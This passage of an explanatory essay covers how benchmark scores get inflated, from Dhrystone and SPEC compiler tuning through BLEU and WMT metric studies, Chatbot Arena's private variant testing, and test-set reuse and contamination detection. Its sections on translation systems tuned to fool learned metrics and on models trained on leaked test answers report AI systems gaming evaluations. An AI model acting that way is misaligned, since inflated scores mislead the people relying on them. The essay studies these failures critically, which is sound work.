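Weicker wanted the program to remain recognizable as Dhrystone, so he left the order and mix of the executed statements almost unchanged. As a result, compilers could still skip some statements, which he considered partly unavoidable in such a small program. He advised users to read the instructions the compiler produced. Few buyers could do that, and as Henning notes, nobody enforced the rules or reviewed results. Four years later, the computer maker in Barber's column was still using version 1.1 with full inlining.

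Weiss (2002), in *Dhrystone Benchmark*, lists ways to "win" that include running an old version without mentioning the version number. Weiss worked for a laboratory that certified scores on a competing set of benchmarks, and so had an interest in Dhrystone's decline. But Weicker himself said in 1999 that Dhrystone was no longer useful for modern processors.

Dhrystone scores were not very informative even when vendors followed the rules. Weiss checked processor designs from ARM and MIPS Technologies, both of which had done so. The designs' scores per megahertz were within about 2% of each other, although one was a 64-bit design with a multiply-divide unit and the other was a 32-bit design without one. Dhrystone fits in a small cache, so it could not measure how either would perform on a program that depends on memory.

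### Where the fault lies

Barber considers whether to blame the benchmark, the rules that allow such optimizations, the companies that advertise the results, or the compilers. He does not blame the compilers, because inlining and advance calculation speed up ordinary programs too, and programmers use them widely. As evidence, he compared the best compiler settings with local optimization alone on the 20 programs of SPEC92, a benchmark suite made largely of real applications. The gains ranged from 15% to 327%, and 11 of the 20 programs more than doubled in speed.

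He blames the people who optimize Dhrystone as far as possible and then label the result MIPS, as if the processor alone had produced it. He compares them to a chemist who adjusts reagent B to make reagent A look effective, and then sells reagent A.

The SPEC92 figures weaken another of his claims, that Dhrystone is so sensitive to optimization that it mostly measures the compiler. Dhrystone's 2.3-fold gain is fairly typical of the real programs he tested. They differ more clearly in the effort required. He writes that a few simple settings get the best out of Dhrystone, while a real program needs analysis and experiment to find out which optimizations help which parts. A buyer who has no time for that, or who runs software that somebody else compiled years ago, will get less of the gain. For old software, Barber proposed that a company claiming its new machine runs the old one's programs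 should also publish scores for the old compiled benchmarks, run unchanged on the new machine.

Whether an optimization is fair depends on what it does for programs unrelated to the test. Weicker thought it fair to write the string routines by hand for speed, because editors and many other programs use them. He also accepted the fast copy when the compiler can determine the string's length and position, since the result is then always correct. He objected to a "Dhrystone switch", a compiler option producing code that works for Dhrystone but may fail elsewhere. It is harder to judge an optimization that is sound and useful but helps the benchmark far more than it helps most other programs.

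### SPEC's first suite and matrix300

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC, was founded in 1988, and computer makers have been among its members throughout. Its first suite, from October 1989, had ten programs. Case's *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, a 1992 report, describes a serious effort to pick programs in everyday use, such as the GNU C compiler and a circuit simulator. SPEC timed each one on a VAX 11/780, which served as the reference machine, and defined a computer's score as

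$$S = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{T_i^{\text{ref}}}{T_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

where *T*ᵢ is the computer's time on program *i*, *T*ᵢ with the label "ref" is the reference machine's time, and *n* is the number of programs. This is a geometric mean. When one computer's score is divided by another's, the reference times cancel out, so the choice of reference machine cannot affect the comparison.

With an ordinary average, the choice of reference machine can change which computer ranks higher. Suppose computer A runs two programs in 1 and 4 seconds, and computer B takes 2 seconds for each. Each computer's ratio for a program is the reference machine's time divided by its own. If the reference machine takes 1 and 4 seconds, A's ratios average 1 and B's average 1.25, so B is ahead. If it takes 4 and 1 seconds, A's average 2.125 and B's still average 1.25, so A is ahead. With the geometric mean, the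 two computers tie in both cases.

SPEC also had safeguards that Dhrystone lacked. It controlled the source code, checked that each program produced acceptable answers, and required testers to disclose enough for others to reproduce a result. Competitors reviewed the results that SPEC published.

One of the ten programs, matrix300, was still easy to exploit. It only multiplied matrices, and *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, from the same textbook supplement, reports that 99% of its running time went on a single line of code. In 1991 an improved compiler for the IBM Powerstation 550 rearranged the multiplication into blocks that fit in the cache, as HPL does. The machine's matrix300 score rose more than ninefold, from at most about 81 times the speed of the VAX to 729.8 times. Eight of the ten programs ran no faster with the new compiler. The highest score on any program other than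 matrix300 was a little over 140.

SPEC had included matrix300 to exercise a computer's memory system, but the new compiler removed most of the memory traffic. A ninefold gain on one of the ten programs multiplies the overall score by the tenth root of nine, a rise of about 25%.

Barber defended the compiler, arguing that the technique let workstations solve a wide class of numerical problems efficiently for the first time. Case agreed that the technique was legitimate and often useful. But he objected that matrix300 carried too much weight in the overall score, which therefore exaggerated how much the technique would help real applications. Although the optimization was fair, the score was a poor guide for anyone whose programs did not multiply large matrices.

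SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suites and made all the programs read their data from disk, so that compilers could no longer do the calculations in advance. The floating-point suite, which covers arithmetic with fractions, grew from six programs to 14. IBM's POWERstation 560 scored 40% lower on the new suite than on the old one, while Sun's SPARCstation 2 scored only 17% lower. If the two machines had scored the same on the 1989 suite, these drops would have left the Sun 38% ahead, although the new programs must account for part of the change. Many makers kept quoting their 1989 scores because they were usually higher.

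### Choosing the programs for CPU2000

Compiler writers can study an unchanging benchmark for years, so SPEC retires its suites and replaces them. *SPEC CPU2000* (Henning, 2000) describes how SPEC's members chose one set of replacements. Henning worked for Compaq, one of the companies involved, so this is an insider's account.

In February 1999 a subcommittee met for a week in Manassas, Virginia, with 34 candidate programs and 18 platforms from seven companies. Only 19 of the programs worked on every platform. Some programs depended on numbers having a particular size in memory, and others exposed faults in a member's compiler. Employees of competing companies worked on these problems together, and the number of outstanding errors fell from 100 to 49 during the week.

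Every machine had to get the same answer and do a comparable amount of work to reach it. One face-recognition program repeated a search until the match stopped improving, and tiny rounding differences changed the number of repetitions. SPEC allowed that number to differ by up to 20% for a single face, with some exceptions, but required the total over all faces to match within 0.1%.

The members then voted. A program gained support if it had many users, put real demands on the hardware or added variety. It lost support if it looked like a fragment of a larger program, as matrix300 had, or if an earlier suite had already used it with much the same workload. Voters had a motive to favour programs that suited their own employers. Henning thinks this motive had limited effect because nobody could test the candidates on a competitor's unreleased hardware, and because a member who openly argued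 for a company's interest would have lost the others' support.

The final suite had 26 programs and replaced CPU95, which SPEC retired on June 30, 2000. Its results reflected more than a chip's clock speed. Two Compaq workstations with the same 500 MHz processor differed by more than 5% on 17 of the 26 programs because they had different caches and memory.

### The 2024 ruling and the ban on "benchmark specials"

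Tuning to the test continued despite real programs and peer review. CPU 2017, a later suite, includes xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents. In February 2024, SPEC began attaching a note to results obtained with an Intel compiler, as ServeTheHome reported in *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). In the note, SPEC says the compiler improved xalancbmk specifically, using "a priori knowledge". This means the compiler relied on facts about the benchmark that it could not have derived from the code it was compiling, an advantage similar to that of a language model trained on test answers.

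Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that more than 2,600 results carry the note. SPEC left them on its website but stopped publishing new results that used the optimization. So many results could accumulate because SPEC relies on testers' honesty and on review by their competitors and, according to its rules, employs no independent auditor.

In the rules for its current suite, CPU 2026, SPEC bans "benchmark specials," which are methods tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they do not reasonably apply to independent, real-world code. A method counts as a special if, for example, it recognizes a benchmark by name or depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark before compilation. A maker can clear a method by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written real program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs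 with the method on and off. If a method meets both the test for a special and the test for clearing it, or neither, SPEC's committee weighs other evidence, such as whether a widely used open-source compiler has adopted it.

The 1.75% test would catch a pure trick, but an optimization can pass it by making one real program 2% faster while making the benchmark nine times faster. Cache blocking would have passed easily in 1991. SPEC deals with this kind of imbalance partly by publishing two kinds of score:

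- For a **base** score, the tester has to compile all the programs in a suite that share a language with the same compiler and the same settings, apart from changes a program needs in order to run at all. This represents a user who cares about speed but does not want to tune each program.
- For a **peak** score, the tester may choose the best settings for each program separately.

Every published result must include the base score, while the peak score is optional. On the Powerstation, IBM's compiler had used special settings for matrix300 and one other program, which the rules for a base score would not allow. Having two scores also partly settles Barber's question of whether a benchmark should measure everyday performance or the best an expert can get.

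### CPU 2026

SPEC (2026) released the current suite on May 5, 2026, and stopped accepting CPU 2017 results for its website in early November. The committee, whose members include AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia, considered more than 70 candidate applications and chose 38. Some appear in two versions, which gives 52 benchmarks in four groups. New benchmarks include a Python interpreter, a chess engine and a program that translates text with a neural network. The memory requirement for some tests rose from 16 to 64 gigabytes. The GNU C compiler in CPU 2026 has 3.8 million lines of code, compared with about 300 in Dhrystone 1.1.

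In *SPEC CPU2026*, Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran the new suite on nine systems. Counting paired versions once, only 3 of the 19 integer programs and 6 of the 19 floating-point programs had appeared in earlier suites. The new suite puts more pressure on the instruction cache, which holds the program's own code. Too little pressure on this cache had been a weakness of the suites since at least 1992, when Case cited an analysis showing that the SPEC92 programs seldom needed more than a small one. Li and colleagues conclude that CPU 2026 is closer than its predecessors to real processor behaviour, although it still puts less pressure on the instruction cache than DCPerf, a suite modelled on data-centre work.

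They also found that four or five programs from each group reproduce 96.4 to 99.9% of the full group's behaviour. Running only those programs could save researchers a lot of time, but a smaller set would be easier to exploit. A ninefold gain on one program raises a 13-program score by 18% and a five-program score by 55%.

CPU 2026 scores depend even more on compiler optimization than CPU 2017 scores did. When ServeTheHome tested desktop chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia with the same open-source compiler, the chips ranked much as they had on the older suite. ServeTheHome expects companies to release compilers that are better optimized for the new tests.

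## Why a score says less about the best systems: selection, noise and BLEU

Compiler writers raised Dhrystone and SPEC scores on purpose. A leaderboard can also overrate its top system when nobody has tuned anything.

### Why the winner disappoints

The simplest model of a benchmark score is

$$S = T + E$$

where *S* is the score, *T* is real-world performance expressed on the same scale, and *E* is everything else, such as a lucky draw of questions or a scoring rule that happens to suit one system. Suppose that *E* averages zero over all systems and is unrelated to *T*. Such an *E* is usually called noise, although part of it may come out the same every time someone runs the test.

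For a system picked at random, the expected noise is zero. For the top scorer it is positive, because a large *E* is one of the ways to reach the top. If *T* and *E* both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a system's real performance is

$$\text{average score} + r^2 \times (\text{its score} - \text{average score})$$

where *r* is the correlation between score and real performance across all systems. With *r* = 0.9, *r*² is 0.81, so each system should expect to lose 19% of its lead over the average. If the average is 50 and the winner scores 70, its real performance is probably about 66. A system that scores 55 loses only one point, and one that scores 30 is probably better than it looks.

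In this model, the winner's score overstates its level, but the scores are still the best available guide to the ranking, and the top scorer is still the best choice, because every lead shrinks by the same proportion. That changes when some systems' scores are noisier than others' or when some makers get more attempts.

### Why close competitors are hard to rank

A correlation depends on which systems people compare as well as on the benchmark. Let σ*T* be the standard deviation of real performance (roughly, a system's typical distance from the average) and σ*E* that of the noise. Then

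$$r = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

Now take only a group of similar systems, whose real performance is spread *u* times as widely as in the full set. The noise is as large as before, so the correlation within the group is

$$r' = \frac{u\,\sigma_T}{\sqrt{u^2\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}} = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

Suppose real performance has a spread of 10 points across all systems and *r* is 0.9. The noise then has a spread of 4.8 points. Among the leaders, real performance might have a spread of only 2.5 points, which makes *u* 0.25. The noise there is nearly twice as large as the real spread, and the correlation falls to 0.46. If real performance and noise both follow bell curves, the benchmark ranks 86% of pairs correctly across the full range but only 65% among the leaders. Random guessing would rank 50% correctly in either group.

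Correlation tends to fall when only the best systems are compared, an effect statisticians call range restriction. A low correlation among the best systems therefore does not by itself show that a benchmark has stopped working. Conversely, including a few very bad systems makes a benchmark look better.

The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line, that the noise is unrelated to real performance and equally large at every level, and that real performance determines which systems are in the group. (If people pick the group by score instead, the same formula holds with *u* measured on the scores, provided that real performance scatters equally widely around the line at every score.) These assumptions can fail. Tuning can make the noise larger near the top, where makers try hardest, while systems of similar design may share quirks that cancel out when people compare them. Machine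 translation is a good place to look for both effects because researchers have collected human ratings of competing systems almost every year for two decades.

### How BLEU works

Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002. It scores a translation by counting the word sequences it shares with one or more human reference translations. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, a 2006 critique by Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, works through an example with four references. The system's sentence begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and continues "which will to Miami, Florida".

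Counting punctuation marks as words, the sentence has 18 words, of which 15 match. The failures are "when", "taken" and a second comma, which earns nothing because no reference has more than one. BLEU then does the same for longer sequences. The references contain 10 of the sentence's 17 pairs of neighbouring words, 5 of its 16 triples and 3 of its 15 runs of four. The four shares, *p*₁ to *p*₄, are 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.20, and the score is their geometric mean multiplied by a penalty for short translations:

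$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-\ell/c}\right) \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *c* is the length of the translation and *ℓ* is the length of the closest reference. Without the penalty, a system could score well by printing only the few words it was sure of. One of the references also has 18 words, so there is no penalty and this sentence gets 0.42, usually written as 42 points. In practice, researchers add up the counts over a whole test set before calculating the shares.

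The evidence for BLEU in 2002 was that it ranked five Chinese-to-English systems much as human judges did and could tell human translations from machine ones. Both findings were real, but five systems are very few for a correlation, and people translated so much better than the machines of that time that even a crude measure could separate them. The US standards institute NIST nevertheless made this kind of scoring the main measure for a DARPA translation programme, and Callison-Burch and colleagues complain that conference papers routinely claimed progress based on a higher BLEU score, without showing a single translation.

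### When BLEU ranked the best entry sixth

BLEU only weakly constrains word order. Where two neighbouring words in a translation do not appear together in any reference, the translation can be split between them and the pieces reordered without losing a match. The 18-word sentence has at least 40,320 arrangements that score as well as the original, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". Replacing "when" and "taken" with "black" and "helicopters" would not lower the score either, since neither original word matched anything.

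No real system produces such sentences, so Callison-Burch and colleagues also looked for failures in practice. In NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, human judges ranked first an entry that BLEU ranked sixth. On a sentence about an Iranian minister who was boycotting a conference, this entry matched 24 single words in the references, while the entry that BLEU ranked second matched 27. The judges gave the translation with 24 matches 4s and 5s out of 5. They gave the other translation, which left out the boycott, 2s and 3s. The better translation had "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and BLEU gives no credit for a synonym that isn't in the references.

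Seven entries had both a BLEU score and ratings from human judges. BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning each entry preserved. Excluding the one entry that was not fully automatic raised this to 87%. For that entry, English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six were statistical systems trained on the same texts, and most of their makers had used BLEU to set the internal weights.

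The same thing happened with Systran, a purely automatic system that translated with hand-written rules. Callison-Burch and colleagues trained a statistical system on just enough text to beat Systran slightly on BLEU, then asked three judges to rate 300 sentences from each. The judges rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score implied.

So *E* in the model includes more than luck, because systems of the same type shared much of BLEU's error. Statistical systems learned to reproduce common word sequences, while rule-based systems and human editors chose other good wordings and lost points for them. This error largely cancels out when systems of the same type are compared, which is why six similar entries lined up so well even though they were close competitors. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore approved of using BLEU to track changes to one system or compare systems of the same type,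 but advised against using it to compare different types.

### The WMT metrics task and the effect of outliers

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has tested rival metrics against human judgement since 2007. Each year, research groups and companies translate a shared set of texts, people rate a sample of the translations, and metric developers submit their metrics' scores for the same translations. The organizers then measure how closely each metric's scores match the human ratings. In 2019, raters used a slider from 0 to 100 to mark how much of the meaning each translation preserved, and a typical system received 1,500 to 2,500 ratings.

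The 2019 results were alarming because metrics seemed to have stopped working for good translations. Across all the systems for a language pair, the leading metrics had correlations with human ratings as high as 0.9. When the organizers dropped the weakest systems one by one, the correlation fell in 7 of 18 language pairs, and with four systems left it was near zero or negative.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, tested that reading by sliding a window of four systems from the bottom of the ranking to the top. If metrics failed on good translations, their correlation with human scores should have fallen steadily as the window moved up, but it rose and fell irregularly. For German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth but put the top four in almost exactly the reverse order. Low correlations appeared in small groups of similar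 systems at every level of quality, as range restriction predicts, and with only four systems, chance also has a large effect on the correlation.

They found a more serious problem in the high correlations. Most language pairs had only 10 to 15 systems, and one or two of those were sometimes far worse than the rest. Any reasonable metric gives a terrible system a low score, and that alone can produce an impressive correlation. Mathur and colleagues removed systems whose human rating was extremely far from the median and calculated the correlations again:

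| Metric | What it compares | English–German, all 22 | Without 2 outliers | English–Kazakh, all 11 | Without 2 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | word sequences | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| chrF | letter sequences | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| YiSi-1 | word meanings | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| YiSi-2 | meanings, with the source text instead of a reference | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

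For English–German, YiSi-2's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across all systems, but no relation to them across the 20 systems left when the outliers were removed. BLEU seemed level with rival metrics until the outliers were removed. On English–Kazakh, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.58 without the two bad systems. The simple model would give the same fall if those two systems accounted for a little over half of the spread in human ratings. An outlier can also make a good metric look worse, as it did for BLEU in NIST's 2005 evaluation and for YiSi-2 on English–Kazakh.

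A researcher with a new idea usually wants to know whether system A is better than system B, which is a narrower question than how well a metric correlates with human ratings. Mathur and colleagues checked 1,362 pairs of systems. Papers typically reported gains of one or two BLEU points, and a gain of that size matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. Even when systems were 3 to 5 points apart, people saw no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs. Averaging several metrics would help less than one might hope, because more than half of each metric's mistakes were shared by all five metrics in the comparison.

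In *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), Kocmi and colleagues used this kind of comparison to evaluate the metrics themselves. They judged each metric by its pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that it puts in the same order as people do. The title refers to a company's choice between releasing a new system and keeping the old one, and they concluded that relying on BLEU alone had led to bad choices. With pairwise accuracy, one terrible system can no longer dominate the result, although every pair that includes it is still easy to order. WMT used this measure from 2021 to 2023, and has since used a refinement that also gives a metric credit for an uncertain ranking where the human ratings are uncertain too.

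### What replaced BLEU, and how it went wrong

Mathur and colleagues wanted researchers to stop using BLEU. Its main successors are learned metrics, which are language models trained to predict human ratings. A learned metric can give credit for "will not attend" when the reference has "would boycott". COMET-22 takes the source text, the translation and a reference as input, and was trained on ratings from earlier WMT rounds. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) started from Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. Some groups skip the training and ask a general-purpose model such as GPT-4.1 to rate each translation.

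Learned metrics had beaten BLEU for years when the 2025 round produced a surprise. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report how well each metric agreed with people on which of two systems was better, averaged over 14 language pairs. They then repeated the calculation without the translation systems that were likely to have been tuned to a metric:

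| Metric | Type | All systems | Without systems likely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | general-purpose model | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | letter sequences | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | word sequences | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| MetricX-25 | learned | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | learned | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | learned, no reference | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Sentinel-src | sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.495 |

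Sentinel-src does not use the translation as input, so its 0.509 is roughly the score of a metric with no information about the systems. COMETKiwi-22, one of the best metrics of its kind in 2022, scored barely higher.

Tuning explains much of COMET-22's poor result. Some developers train their systems with a learned metric as the reward. Others have the system write many candidate translations of each sentence and keep the one that a metric scores highest. *E* is then no longer independent, because the system has searched for translations that the metric overrates. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organizers warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that choose among candidates in this way, and said that the human ranking would replace it. BLEU's result barely changed when the tuned systems were removed, probably because few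 developers still optimize for it.

But removing those systems only brought COMET-22 level with BLEU, when it should have been well ahead. Lavie and colleagues point to harder and longer texts, fewer passages per language and a wider variety of languages, and they call for further analysis. BLEU was imprecise in that round too. A difference of 0.87 points was usually statistically significant, meaning that a different sample of sentences would probably not reverse it. But the difference had to be 3 points to give 80% confidence that people would also see a significant difference. A larger test set makes the score steadier but doesn't remove the part of *E* that comes from BLEU's own biases.

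Other tests in the 2025 round were designed to expose specific weaknesses:

- Some systems translated into Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic. On a scale that combines missed failures with false alarms, a second human rater scored 86% at spotting disastrous Serbian translations, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET-22 42% and BLEU 18%.
- Reference-free metrics, COMETKiwi among them, often gave high marks to translations that began faithfully and then drifted into fluent text with no basis in the source.
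- Given two translations that differed only in the gender of a worker whose gender the source did not specify, every metric tested gave significantly different scores. Most preferred the masculine version, except in jobs such as nursing and cleaning.
- On 11 language pairs involving languages of sub-Saharan Africa, most metrics had correlations below 0.4 with human ratings.

WMT (2026) made judging translation quality in context a primary focus of the 2026 round and again invited researchers to submit tests of this kind.

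### The best of ten equal variants

A translation system that keeps the best-rated of many candidates is doing on each sentence what a company can do with whole models. Suppose a company trains ten variants of a model that are equally good, tests all of them and reports only the highest score. The noise in a single score has a standard deviation of σ. The chance that one variant's noise stays below 1.5σ is 93.3%, and the chance that all ten stay below it is 0.933¹⁰, or about one-half. So it is an even bet that the reported score is at least 1.5σ too high. The average excess is slightly larger:

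| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the best score, in units of σ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.00 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. An equally good rival that submits only one model will usually rank lower.

Real variants differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them is genuine. If the variants' real performance is spread as widely as the noise, luck accounts for half of the winner's expected lead over the average variant. Testing the winner again on fresh data would show how much of its lead was luck, because luck does not carry over. Choosing a variant by its score is therefore good engineering, but that score is a biased estimate of the variant's quality.

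### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, avoids fixed questions. Anyone can type in a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength *R* such that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points means about 52%. Two models can be ranked without being compared directly, because their results against a common opponent link them. But the method assumes that each rating comes from an unbiased sample of votes.

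*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that some companies could test many variants privately and withhold the results. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. No academic laboratory had any. The paper discloses that many of its contributors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after one of their models seemed to appear in fewer votes than its rivals.

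They also submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which suggests a σ of about 11 if these are the usual 95% margins. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, the variants scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

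With the same σ, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high. The paper's simulations suggest larger gains, but its figures conflict, with about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Both figures would include some real improvement, because the simulated variants also differed in strength. The experiments with real models are better evidence, and they show that a few extra attempts can move a developer up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

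The operators replied that their rules already dealt with this. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes their statement: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." He points out that this doesn't answer the objection, because if a company releases its highest-scoring variant, the highest score is the one published. The rule would remove the bias only if the published rating excluded the votes the company used to choose the variant. If those votes were included, the effect of luck would shrink gradually as new votes came in after the release. Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every result, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

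The two sides also disagree about how often each model should be shown to voters. On the busiest days, one model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest share for the small company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena, since renamed Arena, says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. The largest laboratories often have several of these models. This policy is reasonable for a popular website, but it is a poor way to rank models, because extra votes are most useful for models whose position is still uncertain.

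A company whose models appear more often in Arena also receives more of its users' prompts, which it can use as training data. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with a 70% share. The benefit on other tasks was limited.

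## When the answers are already known: leaked and reused test sets

Arena's users type in new prompts every day. Most AI benchmarks are instead fixed files of questions that anyone can download, often with the answers. This can inflate scores in three ways:

- Developers try many designs on the same questions and keep the ones that score best. Even if no model trains on the questions, they influence which designs survive.
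- The questions or answers get into a model's training data, which is called contamination.
- A model finds the answers while it is taking the test, for instance on the web or in a software project's history.

### Reusing one test set

According to statistical theory, researchers should keep a test set locked away. Hardt writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that machine-learning researchers instead put theirs on the internet and repeatedly scored models on them.

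In theory, reusing a test set can greatly inflate scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 true-or-false questions and reports only the total score. Someone who knows nothing submits 100 sheets of random answers, reverses every sheet that scored below half, and then gives the majority answer to each question. The final sheet will get about 60% right, but the same person would still get only about 50% on new questions. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman et al., 2019) states that after *k* scores on a test of *n* such questions, the worst possible inflation is proportional to √(*k*/*n*). It also proves that the inflation can be much smaller when each question has many possible answers.

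Researchers had competed on ImageNet for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether reuse of the test set had inflated scores. They built a new test set of 10,000 images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the original test, choosing from photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Workers on the same online platform as before, following nearly the same instructions, picked out the images that fitted each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test set, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%.

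A drop like this can come from reuse, from a difference in difficulty, or from chance. Chance accounts for only about one point with 10,000 images. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer designs had come out of more rounds of tuning on the test, so they should have lost more if reuse was to blame. In fact they lost slightly less:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

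Models that scored 10 points higher on the original test scored about 11 points higher on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. Small differences in difficulty are therefore a likelier cause of the gap between the two tests than reuse of the original. When Recht and colleagues used only the images that workers had chosen most often for each label, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. They acknowledge that their method would miss score inflation that was equal for every model.

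Evidence from Kaggle contests also suggests that reuse does little harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred of these contests, in which entrants tuned their models against a public ranking, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the winner. It found little sign that the public rankings had misled entrants. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* offers a reason. ImageNet models agree with one another far more than their accuracy alone would imply, which limits how much anyone can gain by picking the best of them.

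The ranking stayed the same even when all the images were replaced. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but as different as possible in other ways. Its 1,000 categories were chosen to avoid ImageNet's, and its pictures came from a web crawl and were selected by their captions, with no human checking. Nine well-known model designs, trained from scratch on these pictures, ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60%, compared with 57 to 85% on ImageNet. Hardt bases his view that rankings carry over better than accuracy levels largely on results like these.

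But ImageNot is another collection of web pictures sorted into 1,000 categories. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tried 19 ImageNet models on six collections that specialists had assembled for practical jobs. They trained each model further on each job and tuned it carefully. The table shows how much the score on the job rose for each extra point on ImageNet, among models that scored above 70% there:

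| Job | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Classifying proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| Classifying satellite images | 0.00 |

On four of the six tasks, ten more points on ImageNet came with a gain of half a point or less. Comparing only strong models lowers a correlation, as it did with BLEU, but does not by itself flatten the slope. The slope could also be flat because the models had reached the highest score possible on the task, but Fang and colleagues ruled this out for eye disease, where extra training images and other changes still raised the score.

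*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) found that, among 500 randomly chosen designs, those with fewer errors on ImageNet also did better on a dataset of insects but worse on one called Powerline. So nearly a decade of reuse did little damage to ImageNet's ranking of models for web photographs, but that ranking was a poor guide to several practical jobs, and would have been even if the test set had been kept secret.

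### Looking for leaks

Competitors on ImageNet mostly trained on the same published images, whereas language models train on huge collections of web text. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how quickly copies of a new benchmark spread across code repositories, forums and other datasets. Most developers do not disclose the text they train on, so outsiders usually have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has seen the questions.

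The most direct check for a leaked test set is to give a model the first half of a question and see if it completes the rest word for word. A long exact match is strong evidence that the model saw the question in training. But the check can miss a model that learned the answer and can't recite the question, and a model may still be able to solve a question it recites.

Statistical versions of this check look for fainter signs, such as unusually high probabilities for the benchmark's exact wording. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them in 335 cases where they knew whether the model had trained on the benchmark, and only 201 of the results were correct. One method compares the benchmark with similar text that was not in the model's training data, but a difference in style can look like a sign of training. Another generates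 its own comparison text, but a benchmark is too small for it to do this well. The last measures whether giving the model another example from the benchmark lowers its confidence, as may happen if it was trained on the material. This method could not distinguish a benchmark's practice questions from its test questions.

Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a long random code, in every file. Developers can filter out any document that contains the code, and a model that can recite it has almost certainly trained on such a document. The method fails if people copy the questions without the code or if a developer does not filter. A model can also learn the code from a page that mentions it without including any questions.

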